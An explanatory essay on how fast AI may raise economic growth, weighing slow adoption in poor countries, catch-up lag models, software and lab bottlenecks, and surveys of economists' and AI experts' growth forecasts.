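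Between 2022 and 2023, the difference in growth between highly exposed and barely exposed industries was about 2 percentage points larger in countries whose preparedness was one standard deviation higher. Gambacorta and colleagues also estimated that AI added an average of 0.6 percentage points more to economy-wide growth in advanced economies than in the country where it added least. The figure for emerging economies was about a third lower.

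The direction of the estimated effect is easier to believe than its size. Two percentage points in one year is a lot for a technology that many firms had barely tried, and well-prepared countries may have recovered from the pandemic differently. The economists also assume that AI is as useful to a bank in Nepal as to one in the United States.

### Could poor countries leapfrog?

Mobile phones are the best counterexample to slow adoption. Mousa notes that under 2% of adults in large parts of sub-Saharan Africa had a landline, but mobile networks reached half of the region's adults in only about twenty years. M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, lifted an estimated 194,000 households in Kenya out of poverty. In *Accelerating AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, the IFC, the World Bank's private investment arm, cites mobile money and off-grid solar power as evidence that countries can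 still leapfrog, or skip stages of technological development.

Tadepalli wrote in *Want Growth?* that leapfrogging "doesn't seem to work". His claim is about how firms produce things, so it is consistent with the success of mobile phones, which a fisherman can use on the day he buys one. A workshop that buys an advanced machine needs engineers who understand it, and firms that upgrade tend to do so a little at a time. Some uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot why a goat is sick, are like using a phone, but reorganising a factory around AI is more like buying an advanced machine.

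But unlike an ordinary machine, AI can also supply some of the expertise its users lack. The World Bank puts much of its hope in "small AI", meaning cheap tools that give advice through text messages or calls to basic phones. Many farmers have never had access to an agricultural expert, so without AI they would get no advice. In 2023 Tadepalli thought technology that lowered the skill needed for service work would be exceptionally valuable, and AI increasingly fits that description.

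Mousa accepts that this could improve many lives but expects a smaller effect on output. AI helps most with office work, but about 57% of workers in low-income countries farm, compared with 3% in high-income countries. A lack of expertise may also not be the main problem. Finding breast cancer early does little good where patients cannot get chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Programmes that teach farmers better methods often increase their knowledge but have inconsistent effects on yields and profits, partly because farmers cannot get credit or have nowhere to sell a larger harvest.

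AI also needs complementary inputs, and Mousa doubts that poor countries will get them soon. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. For the poorest fifth of the region's population, the cheapest device that can go online costs about 99% of a month's income.

A valuable enough technology could attract investment in whatever it needs, such as a power line to a town without electricity if AI promised enormous profits there. Mousa replies that electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet hundreds of millions of Africans still lack it. Investors also gain little from fixing one shortage if several others remain.

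This is a good reply to anyone who thinks usefulness is enough for a technology to spread. It is less convincing as a prediction about AI, because about nine in ten people worldwide now have electricity, and a phone can charge from a small solar panel without a power line. AI advice by phone could therefore spread much faster than electricity did. Factories that run on AI would still need reliable power and most of the other things factories in poor countries lack.

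Mousa (2026), in *We don't know why Malawi is poor*, extends the argument about shortages. Malawi is a democracy that has had no war and no resource boom to distort its economy. Agricultural technology has improved substantially, yet subsistence farming still dominates. Mousa concludes that technology is not the main constraint, and that anyone who forecasts AI-driven growth in such a country should explain why the gains would not disappear as earlier ones did.

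One reader objected by pointing to Malawi's economic institutions, since the country ranks 147th out of 165 on an index of economic freedom. Another complained that Mousa hardly engages with what AI makes possible. That seems fair, because better seeds help only with farming, while sufficiently advanced AI might help with many of Malawi's problems. A third reader supported Mousa, arguing that even perfect advice would not make small maize farms prosperous, because people will buy only so much maize.

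AI could also affect Malawi without anybody there adopting it. One reader suggested that as AI takes over office work, demand for manual labour will rise, and poor countries should prepare to export it. VoxDev suggests that demand for their service exports, however, could fall. India grew partly by selling software and back-office work abroad, and poorer countries had hoped to follow, starting with simple jobs such as copyediting and basic coding. AI can increasingly do those jobs for the foreign customers.

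## Would slow adoption prevent AI from accelerating world growth?

Slow adoption in poor countries would not by itself stop AI from accelerating world growth, because rich countries and China produce most of the world's output. World growth is an average of growth rates, weighted by how much each group of countries produces:

$$g_{\text{world}} = s_F \, g_F + (1 - s_F) \, g_P$$

Here $s_F$ is the frontier economies' share of world output, $g_F$ is their growth rate, and $g_P$ is the growth rate of all other economies. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier economies produce 60% of output and grow by 20% a year because of AI, while the rest hardly use AI and grow by 4%. World output then grows by 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 13.6% in the first year. World growth rises as the frontier's share of output rises. After ten years, frontier economies produce about 86% of output and the world grows by about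 17.8% a year. Even if the other economies never grew, world growth would start at 12%.

The example probably gives slow adopters too much weight. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), low- and middle-income countries outside China have 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. Their combined income is therefore about $23 trillion a year, or roughly a fifth of world output. But these countries have about two thirds of the world's people, so world growth could be very fast while most people gained little from it.

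World growth cannot exceed growth in the fastest-growing group. If explosive growth means 30% a year for the whole world, frontier economies would have to grow at least that fast. In the first year of the example, they would need to grow by about 47%.

### What a delay would cost poor countries

Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the Coefficient Giving essay, makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. Latham-Proença takes fast AI-driven growth at the frontier as given and works out what happens if poor countries get the same boost later. The calculation uses a task model of automation from the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Tadepalli also discussed in 2024:

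$$Y = (K/f)^{f} \times (L/(1-f))^{1-f}$$

The economy consists of many tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines ($K$) do a fraction $f$ of them and people ($L$) do the rest. Suppose the number of machines doubles but the number of workers stays the same. If machines do 40% of tasks, output rises by 32%, because people still do the other 60%. If machines do 90% of tasks, output rises by 87%, and if they do everything, it doubles.

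With full automation, growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines. Latham-Proença assumes 18% a year, based on a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the simulation, two dollars' worth of machines produce one dollar of output a year, people eventually invest 56% of output in new machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18, or 18% a year. If people invested 25% of output instead, growth would be 2.5% a year. People would have good reason to invest more when machines are this productive, but 56% is a lot. In the technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), Latham-Proença calls the 18% a published benchmark, not a precise forecast.

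In the central case, frontier economies take 15 years to reach full automation, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. One reason for the delay is that low wages make automation less profitable. Latham-Proença gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates on loans to buy machines and have less of the electricity and skilled management that machines need.

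The model combines these disadvantages in a formula for the lag:

$$D = h \log_2 R$$

$D$ is the lag in years, and $h$ is the number of years machine costs take to halve. $R$ is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country than in the rich one. If the ratio is ten times higher and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years.

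Nobody has measured the tenfold disadvantage. The ten-year lag is based mainly on Comin and Mestieri's estimates, which imply that recent digital technologies reached slow-adopting countries six to eight years after fast-adopting ones. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poor countries also use new technology less intensively. Under the formula, faster falls in machine costs both speed up automation and shorten the lag, so extremely fast automation is hard to combine with a long lag. If costs halved every year, a tenfold disadvantage would cause a lag of only 3.3 years.

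Full automation adds 16 percentage points to growth, so a ten-year lag eventually costs a country the equivalent of ten years of that boost:

$$\frac{\text{income without the lag}}{\text{income with the lag}} = e^{0.16 \times 10} \approx 4.95$$

By year 25, average income in the developing world is therefore about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag, though still much higher than today. The model's equations give about $22,000 with the lag and $108,000 without it, compared with $4,200 now.

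The loss is smaller if AI automates less. If machines take over only half of the tasks people do today, frontier growth reaches 7.7%, and the lag leaves incomes a bit above half of what they would be without it. Latham-Proença has no useful estimate of how far automation will go, and concedes that the argument matters much less if robots can't do most physical work, since poor countries could then specialise in it.

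Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that many countries never complete adoption. Electricity still hasn't reached everyone. The few countries that did catch up started with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings, and AI may close that route by automating the low-wage work. Latham-Proença agreed that the model is probably too optimistic about this. The reply was that lower final levels of automation in poor countries would make it even more important to help them catch up.

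That reply successfully defends the essay's conclusion, but it means that a ten-year lag may greatly understate the problem. Andersen's objection matters little for world output, however. After 15 years in the central case, frontier economies are growing by 18% a year and poor countries by about 5%. World growth would be very high even if growth in poor countries stayed at that rate.

### Bottlenecks in rich countries

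Anyone arguing against explosive growth therefore has to show that something also holds AI back inside frontier economies. Software is a good place to look, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

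Developers who adopted every generation of AI coding tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (versions packaged for people to use). Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review and assemble what AI writes.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. Suppose a stage of production combines code $X$ and human review $H$ with equal weights, which are illustrative:

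$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2} H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Starting with one unit each of code and review, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and infinite code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review doubles output.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take longer to find them. Either way, the result resembles Tadepalli's example of improved seeds that farmers don't buy.

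The study may understate the tools' benefit because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. Releases also rose more with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised them by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer added about 20%, so the bottleneck has reduced progress but not stopped it.

Scientists describe a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on how scientists use Google's Gemini with a survey of over 600 scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help with checking AI's output. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. If AI generates hypotheses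 faster than laboratories can test them, the number of discoveries grows only as fast as testing does.

Usage data fit this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had all joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

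### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

All of this evidence comes from people using AI for part of a job, but the strongest argument for explosive growth is about AI that does the whole job, including review, experiments and physical production. In the software example, infinite code was nearly useless because the amount of review was fixed. AI that reviewed code as well as a person would remove that limit, and output could then grow with the number of computers.

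Research on AI itself may be the first place where this happens. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), shortages of computing power or training data could slow the feedback between better AI and faster AI research. However, a richer economy can pay for more computing power and data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a second source of feedback.

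Automating production may matter more than automating research. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. This seems to conflict with Tadepalli's 2024 summary of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating production had modest effects, probably because that result involves only partial automation. As long as people have to do some essential tasks, extra machines add less and less. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion fits Tadepalli's view that advanced robotics might do more for growth than extra ideas.

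Growth could also accelerate sharply without robots or a research boom. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three scenarios to 2030 in which AI automates office and professional work but not physical work. In the modest one, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold it back.

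The extreme scenario already includes bottlenecks, since Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. But they also assume how widely firms will use AI, which is what a sceptic would dispute. They call the scenarios illustrations and give them no probabilities.

AI could speed up its own adoption too. An AI system that can do an accountant's job can probably also help move a company's records into a new format and train the staff. Latham-Proença similarly suggests that AI might do the work of chemical engineers that a Nigerian plant can't find, but doubts that this would overcome the other barriers in poor countries. Those barriers are lower in rich countries. New companies that rely on AI from the start could also take customers from companies that are slow to change, if markets let the new companies grow. Tadepalli's essay on American productivity gives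 some reason to doubt that markets would.

Some delays would remain even then. Researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see what happens to patients, and a power station needs land and permits. But a delay only postpones growth. Growth would stay low permanently only if some essential step stayed slow however much money and AI people put into speeding it up.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

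Most economists expect growth to stay close to normal. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups to forecast US growth. They also asked for forecasts that assume rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and can do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The median forecasts of average annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 were:

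| Group | Overall forecast | Forecast if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy, and superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. Each group's median growth forecast was far below 30% even with rapid AI progress, although some experts predicted growth well above 10%. Economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Much of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive.

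The economists surveyed most often gave slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. This is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but it is weaker for the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt AI that already surpassed people at most tasks. An economist who still expects growth of only 3.5% has to think that adoption will take even longer, that some bottlenecks will last, or that something else will hold growth back. The economists also mentioned other obstacles, including ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

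Latham-Proença says these forecasts fall short of 18% growth because forecasters don't assume full automation. The International Monetary Fund doesn't assume it either. Even its high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds only about 4% to GDP over ten years.

If the AI experts' 5.3% applied to all frontier economies and other countries grew by 4%, the world economy would grow by just under 5% a year. That would be well above the historical rate of about 3%, but far below explosive growth.
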